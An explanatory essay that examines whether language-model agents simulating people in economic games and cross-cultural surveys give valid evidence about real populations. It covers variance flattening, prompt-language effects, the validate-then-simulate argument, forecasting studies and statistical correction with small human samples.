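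Models can also exaggerate national differences. In the real survey, countries with stronger family ties are somewhat more altruistic, with a correlation of 0.27. In GPT-4o's version, the correlation is 0.57.

The researchers measured flattening by counting the different scores among the simulated people in each country and comparing that count with the real data. On average, the simulated people produced about a quarter as many different scores as real people, and for altruism only a tenth as many. The altruism figure is probably too low, because the original survey filled in some missing answers with estimates, which added extra values to the human data. Trust is a cleaner test because it uses one question with 11 possible answers and has no filled-in values. Even there, the most varied model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, used only about seven of the 11 answers in a typical country.

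Flattening can make stereotyping look worse than it is. Suppose women in some country would donate €102 on average and men €100, with a standard deviation of €20 within each gender. The gap is 0.1 standard deviations. If a model gets both averages right but reduces the standard deviation to €5, the gap becomes 0.4 standard deviations, although it is still €2. The researchers standardised the scores before comparing gender gaps, so flattening may explain some of the exaggeration. The simulated data are misleading either way, because they make gender appear to predict generosity much better than it does.

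The study found more varied answers for poorer countries and more uniform ones for richer countries. One might expect the opposite, because models have less text about poorer countries. The more varied answers aren't necessarily more realistic, since a model that is unsure how to answer in a language it handles poorly will also give varied answers.

### When simulated people do well

The best results come from giving agents more information than a nationality. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* used real survey answers from a country to write descriptions of individual people's values, then had a model answer as each person in a sample of these descriptions and combined the answers. This lowered the error across countries, most of all for underrepresented populations, and produced a spread of answers close to the human one. Language models therefore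 need not flatten the differences between people. However, the variety came from data about real people and not from the model, so the method works only where someone has already surveyed the population.

A newer model also predicted individual choices well, though only for one country. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in things like income, lifespan and working conditions, and asked which life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

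That is impressive, but a model can achieve it without any variety in its answers. If 70% of people prefer the first life, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a model that always picks the more popular life agrees with a random person 70% of the time. Such a model has to know what most Americans prefer, which is useful in itself, but it doesn't have to represent the other 30%.

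In the broadest test using the dictator game, GPT-4 predicted people's choices instead of playing. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions of 108 experiments from 12 countries. They gave GPT-4 each set of instructions and asked it to imagine 1,000 people living in that experiment's country and estimate how many would make each choice.

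GPT-4 correctly predicted that gifts in the 94 standard games would cluster at nothing, half and everything, but it got the sizes of the clusters wrong. The figures for the 41 games with full data were as follows.

| Gift | Real players | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

Across the 94 games, GPT-4 predicted an average gift of 42.4%, compared with an actual average of 30.6%. It overestimated the gift in 74 of them. It was not significantly less accurate for experiments published after its training data ended, which suggests that it was doing more than repeating published figures. It was also not significantly less accurate for experiments outside English-speaking countries. This is encouraging, but the test only compares English-speaking countries with all the others, and all of the experiments had instructions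 available in English. It does not establish that GPT-4 could rank the 12 countries by generosity.

GPT-4 also correctly predicted that fewer dictators would give money, and fewer would split it equally, if the rules also let them take money from the other player. A model may therefore help a researcher predict which way a rule change will shift behavior, even if its estimate of the average is 12 points too high.

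### The same game in another language

Researchers can change the language of the conversation instead of naming a nationality. *LLMs show distinct cultural biases in English vs Chinese prompts* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a study by Jackson Lu and Lu Doris Zhang that tested GPT and Baidu's ERNIE in English and Chinese. The models leaned towards autonomy and formal logic in English and towards social harmony in Chinese. This matches a familiar contrast between American and Chinese people, but the study did not use games with money.

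Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, ran an ultimatum game in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. Two different models divided 100 units and, unlike in the standard game, could exchange several messages before settling. The researchers tested every pair from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with each model in both roles. They ran 30 games for each assignment of roles, or 360 per language.

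| Language | First offer | Games ending in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 87% |

First offers were about five points lower in Punjabi and differed highly significantly from those in each of the other languages. Offers in Gujarati and Hindi did not differ significantly from those in English. Acceptance was lower in all three Indian languages, though the difference for Hindi could be due to chance.

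The researchers reworded the instruction twice and once wrote it in the target language's script. Punjabi offers remained the lowest each time, so one awkward phrase is unlikely to have caused the shift.

The lower acceptance rates are harder to attribute to language. The rules were in English in every condition, but only the games in Indian languages included an added instruction to speak and bargain only in that language and to "negotiate accordingly". An instruction to bargain could by itself make models haggle for longer and agree less often, and the games did last longer in all three Indian languages. The instruction can't explain the low Punjabi offers, because Hindi and Gujarati had the same kind of instruction and no such drop. The researchers could have separated the effect of the instruction from that of the language by telling the English-speaking agents to bargain as well.

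Sinha and colleagues did not compare the models with human players, so the experiment does not link the shift to how Punjabi speakers behave. They state that the results are not evidence about real negotiating practices or cultural norms. The five-point shift is also small compared with the effect wording can have within one language. Capraro and colleagues discuss a dictator game in which people could give everything or nothing, and experimenters changed only the English verb for the choice. The share of people who acted generously was 5% when the verb was "boost" and 29% when it was "steal". A translator who picks a slightly harsher verb could create a larger gap than the one between Punjabi and English.

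Research on the prisoner's dilemma shows how easily a difference between languages can be mistaken for a cultural one. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had models play the game repeatedly in five languages. Defecting in every round was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, and models cooperated most in French. The paper calls this pattern a "cultural-linguistic clustering".

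*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) used the same five languages and is more cautious. Its Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the outcomes as penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward, an inconsistency inherited from existing files. The paper therefore treats the languages as five different prompts rather than translations of one. It also counts a reply as a defection if the program fails three times to interpret it, so a model that writes less clearly in one language would appear less cooperative in it. Neither flaw proves that the earlier paper's Arabic result is an artefact. The later paper's Chinese prompts had the same faulty wording, yet the earlier paper found models fairly cooperative in Chinese. But a researcher has to rule out such problems before attributing the difference to Arab culture, and would then still need to show that Arabic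 speakers defect more often than French speakers.

### Chinese and American models

In the ultimatum games that Araujo and Uhlig ran, two American models, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, made very different offers, and the Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, made offers between theirs. If models absorbed the habits of their home countries, the two American models should have played alike, and DeepSeek-R1 should have played differently from them.

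Results from the trust game support the same conclusion. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) compares Chinese and American models as players and reports a "collapse" in the trust shown by newer GPT models. American culture did not change between OpenAI's releases, so the cause must be how the company built or trained the newer models.

In the simulated Global Preference Survey, DeepSeek V3 also fell within the range of the American models. It reproduced eight of the country findings, more than most of those models but fewer than GPT-4o. In Lu and Zhang's study, the American and the Chinese model shifted in the same direction when the prompt was in Chinese, which suggests that the language of the prompt can matter more than where the model's developer is based.

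These comparisons cover only a few models from each country, and none includes data from Chinese and American people playing the same game. A Chinese model could still be better than GPT at playing as a Chinese person when told to, even if its default play is no more Chinese than GPT's.

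## Whether a match with one population is evidence about another

Suppose that a language model plays the ultimatum game much as American students do, and a researcher wants to know how farmers in a remote village would play. Nobody has run the game there. To use the model as evidence about the farmers, the researcher has to argue roughly as follows:

1. The agent plays like the source population (the students).
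2. It does so because it has captured whatever produces the students' choices.
3. The same thing produces choices in the target population (the farmers).
4. The agent's play is therefore evidence about the target population.

Researchers rarely spell this argument out. Hullman and colleagues describe a common practice, "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers check a model against people in one setting and then rely on it in another where they have no human data. Some change only a detail of the setting, such as the number of rounds in a game. Others propose simulating people who are hard to reach, or people from the past. The check supports only the first premise, so the argument depends more on the other two as the new setting gets further from the old one.

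### Does the agent match the source population?

Researchers can test the first premise directly, and many default agents fail the test. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* lists 15 studies from 2022 to 2026 that compared models with people in strategic games, and all 15 reported at least one measurable difference. A model that differs from people on one measure can still match them on another.

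One lenient measure is how common a model's answers are among people. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues used it in their Turing test of behaviour. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* reports that they found a model's answer was, averaged over several games, more typical of people than a random person's answer was.

A model that always makes the same offer can score higher than people do. Suppose 50% of people offer half of the money, 30% offer 40% of it, and 20% offer 30% of it. If the score is the share of people who make the same offer, a randomly chosen person scores 38% on average (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), while a model that always offers half scores 50%.

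A model whose answers vary less than a population's could pass for one member of that population but couldn't represent all of it. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about how the population plays have to treat the model's answers as a sample of the whole population, so the missing variety counts as a failure.

### Matching for the same reasons

The second premise is harder to test because different mechanisms can produce the same output. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) gives the example of a digital clock and an analogue one. The digital display predicts where the analogue clock's hands are at any time of day, but it would be wrong to conclude that both clocks tick.

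The essay applies this to Centaur, which was trained on more than 10 million responses from 160 psychology studies. Centaur closely predicted people's responses in experiments outside its training data, but it treated cutting off a village elder's beard to shame him as morally equivalent to cutting it off to shave him. The two descriptions differ by one letter, and few people would judge the acts alike.

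*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) reports a similar problem in a less familiar research setting. Without examples of human behaviour, none of the models behaved much like people, and adding examples helped only slightly. Likewise, models that had looked human under the usual rules of the ultimatum game no longer did when Bin Tareaf altered the payoffs.

A researcher who has checked an agent against the target population doesn't need to know why it works, so the second premise is unnecessary in that case. Similarly, a digital clock is a good guide to an analogue one, despite their different mechanisms, if someone has compared the two. Without such a check, the main reason to expect the match to extend to new people is that the agent and the people choose in similar ways. The second premise therefore matters most for people whom nobody has studied, who are also the people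 for whom an agent would be most useful.

### Are the causes the same elsewhere?

The third premise is about two groups of people, so even a perfect match between a model and students can't support it. The evidence from people playing these games, which could support it, is mixed.

Students playing the ultimatum game refuse some low offers, contrary to the prediction that responders will accept any positive amount. Henrich and colleagues found that this prediction roughly fits responders in about half of their 15 small-scale societies. In some of these societies, nearly all offers were close to 50%, so responders had few low offers to refuse. But the Quichua accepted every offer, although more than half of the offers they received were 30% or less. Whatever makes students refuse low offers was either absent among the Quichua or had no effect in this game.

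The third premise could also be true even if the two populations play differently. If Baumard and Sperber are right, people everywhere share a sense of fairness but differ in whose money they think the stake is. Someone would still have to ask the farmers how they see the money before an agent that had captured this shared sense could play as they do.

Researchers who give the agent a description of the target population must instead assume that the description changes the agent's play in the same way that living in that society changes people's play. This assumption failed for González Bonorino and colleagues' agents when they played as proposers, and for most simulated nationalities in the survey of economic preferences.

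### Four possible conclusions

"Evidence about the target population" can mean several things. The table lists four conclusions, from strongest to weakest, and what each one requires.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The target population plays like the source population | Data from people in both populations |
| The agent predicts how the target population plays | Forecasts that agree with the target population's play |
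| The agent suggests hypotheses about the target population | Hypotheses that turn out true more often than those researchers would otherwise test |
| The agent shows only what people have written down | Evidence that its play comes from its training text |

The first conclusion is only about people. The second can be true even if the first is false. For example, an agent told to play as a Machiguenga might correctly offer 26%, which is much less than students offer.

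The third conclusion is easy to reach, because a novel or a chance conversation can also suggest a hypothesis. An agent is useful only if its suggestions are better than the alternatives. Hullman and colleagues describe a project in which simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Many effects in social science are small, so agents may be least reliable in the cases where researchers most need help choosing what to test.

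Even the fourth conclusion can be wrong, because post-training also shapes how a model plays. An offer of half may not reflect what people have written about dividing money.

### How much should a match change a researcher's mind?

Under Bayes' theorem, how much a finding should change the probability of a hypothesis depends on how much more likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The numbers in the following example are invented.

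Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that the farmers in a region play as the agent does. The agent then turns out to match American students. Suppose the chance of this was 0.80 if the farmers play like the agent and 0.78 if they don't. The two figures are close because the match depends on the model and the students, and the farmers influence neither. The probability that the farmers play like the agent becomes:

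(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.78) ≈ 0.506

The researcher has learned almost nothing about the farmers, even though the agent passed its test.

Now suppose the researcher instead records what the agent predicts for the farmers, and a field team then runs the game in one village. If farmers in the region do play like the agent, the forecast has a 0.6 chance of coming true, since the sample is small and the village may be unusual. If they don't, it has a 0.2 chance of coming true by luck. A successful forecast raises the probability to:

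(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

It would take more than 40 independent matches of the first kind to have the same effect. Even matches from different models wouldn't be independent, because many commercial models give nearly identical answers.

Someone who thinks the 0.78 is too high would have to explain why a model should be worse at matching American students just because farmers elsewhere play differently. Models may learn a behaviour more reliably if people all over the world share it. That could justify a somewhat lower figure, but probably not one as low as 0.2, because the training text contains so much about Americans.

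Real simulations can be just as uninformative. In the project that repeated 156 published experiments with language models, the models' highest rates of significant results were about the same whether or not people in those experiments had shown an effect.

### A small average error can hide a useless forecast

A hypothetical agent that offers 44% whatever society it is supposed to represent would exactly match the mean offers of the Orma and the Shona. Its offer would be one percentage point too high for the Au and the Achuar, and 19 points too high for the Quichua. Across the 15 societies that Henrich and colleagues studied, it would miss the mean offer by an average of 7.3 points.

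Predicting each society's mean offer from the average of the other 14 gives an average error of 6.8 points, which is slightly better than the agent did with no information about any of these societies. The best single guess for all 15 societies, 38%, has an average error of 6.3 points, but nobody could have known to choose it without seeing the results.

The agent also doesn't predict which of two societies gives more, because it predicts a tie for every pair. The 15 societies form 105 pairs, and the mean offers differ in 103 of them. An agent that offered 15 points too much for every society would have twice the average error but would put all 103 pairs in the right order. That agent would be far more useful for studying why societies differ.

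Agents given cultural descriptions matched people's offers less closely than a fixed offer of 44% did. In the five societies with data, the divisions that González Bonorino and colleagues' agents accepted differed from people's mean offers by about 19 points on average, compared with 8 points for the fixed offer. The comparison is rough because these agents did not name offers.

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) found a similar problem with climate attitudes in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. They used a survey that asked about 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and how many of their compatriots they thought would do so. They then asked four models to predict each country's average answer to the second question.

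Claude 3.5 Haiku had the smallest average error, 5.06 percentage points, when the prompt included facts about each country. But guessing the global average of 41.31% for every country gives an error of only 5.44 points. When the models received only the countries' names, their predictions had almost no correlation with the real answers. Adding information about income, education, religion, inequality and temperature did not help.

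The correlation rose only when the prompt included the share of people in the country who had said they would give. Claude's correlation reached about 0.5, and those of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.70 despite average errors of about 14 and 15 points. Much of this correlation may come from the models passing on the figure in the prompt, since the real answers to the two questions have a correlation of 0.73.

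In a follow-up, Claude estimated how many people would give and used those estimates to answer the second question. Its answers were unrelated to the real ones. A model that needs survey data from a country to predict that country's other answers isn't much help where nobody has done a survey. Powdthavee and Geiger draw the same conclusion about their method, though the models they tested are no longer the strongest.

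Errors that are more common in one group than in another can bias a comparison between them, even if most predictions are right. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled cases with 90% accuracy, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from those labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

### The best case for generalising

Besides a model's match with students, defenders of simulation can point to how much people in different societies have in common. Henrich and colleagues found no society in which proposers commonly offered the smallest possible amount, and half was the most common offer in seven of the 15 societies.

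Second, most of the variation in ultimatum offers is between people in the same society. Differences between societies accounted for about 12% of the variation in the first round of fieldwork and 23.5% in the second. Predicting each person's offer from their society's mean, rather than the overall mean, would therefore reduce the typical error by only 6% in the first round (√0.88 ≈ 0.94) and 13% in the second (√0.765 ≈ 0.87).

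Third, models can forecast experiments that were not in their training data. The strongest evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). The study used plans that economists register before running an experiment, and results that became public only after the models' training data ended. The models, which had no internet access, forecast treatment effects, meaning how much an intervention changes an outcome compared with no intervention.

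The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was tested on 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers. The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of the ranges did. The ranges were wider for effects that proved harder to predict.

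Simulated participants have had some success too. Steve Bickley describes a study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar in which GPT-4 estimated how people would respond in 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were about twice as large. Averaging the model's predictions with people's forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

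Training on earlier experiments can also improve a model's predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data from a collection of 210 experiments with about 400,000 participants. In studies the model had not seen, its predictions were 26% closer to people's responses than those of the same model without this training.

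### Replies on both sides

The first argument works without a language model. Researchers ran the game in these societies and found that people rarely make the smallest possible offer. Those results are enough to predict that people in a new society will probably offer more than the minimum too, and a model's match with students adds no further evidence.

The large variation within societies is also a problem for replacing people with default agents, because many of these agents make nearly the same offer every time. Knowing a person's society may help little in predicting their offer, so an agent could predict individual offers fairly well and still miss the difference between the Quichua and the whale hunters of Lamalera, which is the kind of difference that a comparison of societies is meant to measure.

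Forecasts of unseen experiments are better evidence, but a treatment effect is only a difference between similar people in the same place. Suppose an appeal to generosity raises gifts from 20% to 25%, and a model predicts a rise from 40% to 45%. The model has the effect right, but both of its predicted amounts are 20 points too high. A researcher who wants to know how much people in an unfamiliar society give needs the amount itself. Vivalt also had the models forecast results rather than take part in the experiments, so their accurate forecasts don't show that they would play as any group of people does.

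Some evidence also suggests that models do worse when differences between groups matter. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tested models on a task in which people judged the accuracy of political headlines. The models could show whether an effect existed and in which direction, but they did not reliably reproduce its size or how much it varied between groups.

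In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted 78% of outcomes across 276 published field experiments. Their method did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are closer to what the ultimatum game measures. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a similar test with 319 experiments. Accuracy was again about 78% overall, but it was lower for studies in non-Western contexts. Since these experiments had already been published, the models may have learned some of the results during training.

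Defenders can answer that field researchers often want to know treatment effects. Someone planning a study with the Tsimane may want to know whether they will give less if the rules allow taking, or more if they know who the recipient is. An agent that mispredicts how much the Tsimane give could still predict these changes correctly. This is a good reply, and it suggests using agents to compare versions of a game within one society instead of comparing societies. That use still assumes that a change in the rules affects the Tsimane in roughly the way it affects the people in the training data.

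Vivalt also reasonably points out that decision-makers often have no experimental evidence, in which case a forecast only has to be better than what people would otherwise guess. For ultimatum offers in an unstudied society, though, researchers can already use the average of the existing field studies. The fixed offer of 44% and the agents with cultural descriptions both did worse than that average. Newer models might do better if they were given a good description of the society and asked to forecast how its members would play. The forecasting results make this more plausible than it would have seemed a few years ago, but they do not test it.

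### Illusions of generalisability

In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, the psychologist M. J. Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri discuss the hope that simulated participants will let scientists study more diverse populations. They warn that if simulated participants become common, scientists could instead keep working with a narrow range of people and tasks while believing that their findings apply more widely than they do.

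Researchers need human data to check a simulation, and most human data come from Western participants doing simple tasks on a computer. Most of the tests that simulations pass will therefore involve these people and tasks. Each success may make the method seem more general, even though nobody has tested it elsewhere. Nautilus adds that researchers have already seen something similar with Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that was cheap and quick, and so drew them towards studies that people could do on a computer at home.

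Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, argues that models appear objective but reflect the views of their engineers and of the people represented in their training text. A researcher who recruits only students knows who the participants are, but it is much harder to know whose behaviour a model's answers represent.

The warning about research habits is a prediction and could be wrong. Simulation is cheap enough that it might free up money for fieldwork. Nautilus mentions one study that spent $2,125 on exploratory work with simulated participants and estimated that the same work with people would cost $375,000. Whether researchers would spend the savings on remote villages or on more simulations depends on what journals and funders reward.

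Some supporters of simulation want data that researchers can use as if it came from people, which is the aim of *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, a leading advocate, Anthis, thinks that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. But *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a review that describes simulating people in settings that the training data cover poorly as the most fundamental barrier. Remote villages are one such setting.

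*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to Crockett and Messeri, accepts their criticism of models that replace participants but says they overlook how models could make research with diverse people easier. Cross-cultural studies are expensive, and some communities have good reasons to distrust researchers. A model could lower some of these barriers as long as researchers check its results with people.

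This reply gives up the strong conclusions but keeps a practical use. If researchers always check the results with the people concerned, they don't have to assume that a match with students extends to anyone else. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether researchers would do the checking. Crockett and Messeri have reason to doubt it, since studies comparing models with people have rarely included new scenarios.

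### Forecasts before fieldwork

The most direct way to justify using an agent for a target population is to run the test that González Bonorino and colleagues recommend, with predictions recorded before the fieldwork. Each prediction has to be specific enough that it could turn out wrong. A forecast that the mean offer will be between 20% and 60% would have been correct in all 15 of the small-scale societies, so a correct forecast that broad would be very little evidence that the agent represents the target population.

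Researchers should also register a simple rival forecast, such as the average from earlier fieldwork, and see whether the agent does better. Testing several societies is more informative than testing one, because a test on a single society can't show whether the agent distinguishes between peoples at all. Five societies can be ranked in 120 different orders, so an agent is unlikely to rank all five correctly by luck.

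The registration needs to include the exact model, prompt, settings and method of turning answers into offers. Otherwise, researchers could try many combinations and report the one that happened to fit. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found that settings that accurately reproduced one feature of the human data often failed to reproduce another, even for people whom the training data probably represent well. Settings tuned to match students' offers may therefore fail to match even the same students' refusals. Crockett recommends models with open documentation, since companies can change commercial models without notice and make a study impossible to repeat.

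### Tests on results the model cannot know

Fieldwork is slow, so researchers may prefer to use existing results that the model can't have seen. Vivalt searched for any public trace of each experiment's findings, excluded papers whose results had come out too early, and asked the models to report any results they recalled. The models did recall some results from the excluded papers. Powdthavee and Geiger asked their models to recite the survey data, compared versions trained before and after its publication, and changed figures in the prompt to see whether the predictions changed. They found little sign of memorisation.

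A model could still match a new session with the Tsimane by reproducing published results from earlier sessions, so a population with no published game results would be a better test.

Researchers can also list every version of a game they want to study, with different stakes and numbers of players, and run a random selection with people. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that used some of these versions to find the best prompts and others to measure accuracy. Because the selection is random, the measured accuracy applies to the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the versions.

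The same logic could apply to societies, but only if researchers chose them at random. Henrich and colleagues deliberately chose some that resembled the Machiguenga and others that differed from them. An agent that matched all 15 societies would be impressive, but this would not give a precise estimate of its accuracy for the rest of the world.

### Correcting a model with a small human sample

Researchers can also combine a model's answers with data from people and use statistics to remove the model's errors. One such method is prediction-powered inference. For a mean offer, it uses this formula:

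corrected mean = human mean + λ × (model's mean for the population − model's mean for the people sampled)

The method chooses the weight λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose 50 villagers play the ultimatum game and offer 30% on average. Researchers create an agent for each villager from their age, household and livelihood, and these agents offer 46% on average. Agents created the same way for 1,000 other people from the same population offer 48%. With λ = 1, the corrected mean is 30 + (48 − 46), or 32%.

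The agents offered 16 points more than the villagers they represented, but this error cancels out because it affects both of the model's means. The model contributes only the difference between those means, which suggests that the sampled villagers are slightly less generous than the population as a whole. If the agents all made the same offer, the two means would be equal and the estimate would stay at 30%, the same as without the model.

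So far, adding predictions to human data has improved precision only slightly. Hullman and colleagues report that one team combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The resulting estimates were as precise as those from at most 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of about 13%, which narrows a confidence interval by only about 6%. Another team found gains of up to 14% in two social surveys.

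The correction also needs enough human data to estimate the model's errors reliably, and by then a researcher may already have enough to answer the question without the model. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* similarly suggests that if researchers need some data from hard-to-reach people anyway, it may be better to spend the effort on collecting more. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when the different corrections improve precision, and they provide software for dividing a budget between human participants and model predictions.

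All of these methods depend on who is in the human sample. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the sample comes from the target population or can be reweighted to match it. Correcting a model with data from the Los Angeles students, who offered 48%, would give a good estimate for Los Angeles students but an estimate about 22 points too high for the Machiguenga. Reweighting can help if a sample has too many young people, but not if it includes nobody who lives as the Machiguenga do. Researchers would still have to run the game with Machiguenga villagers, and a gain of 13% would be equivalent to adding about three people to the 21 proposers Henrich recruited.
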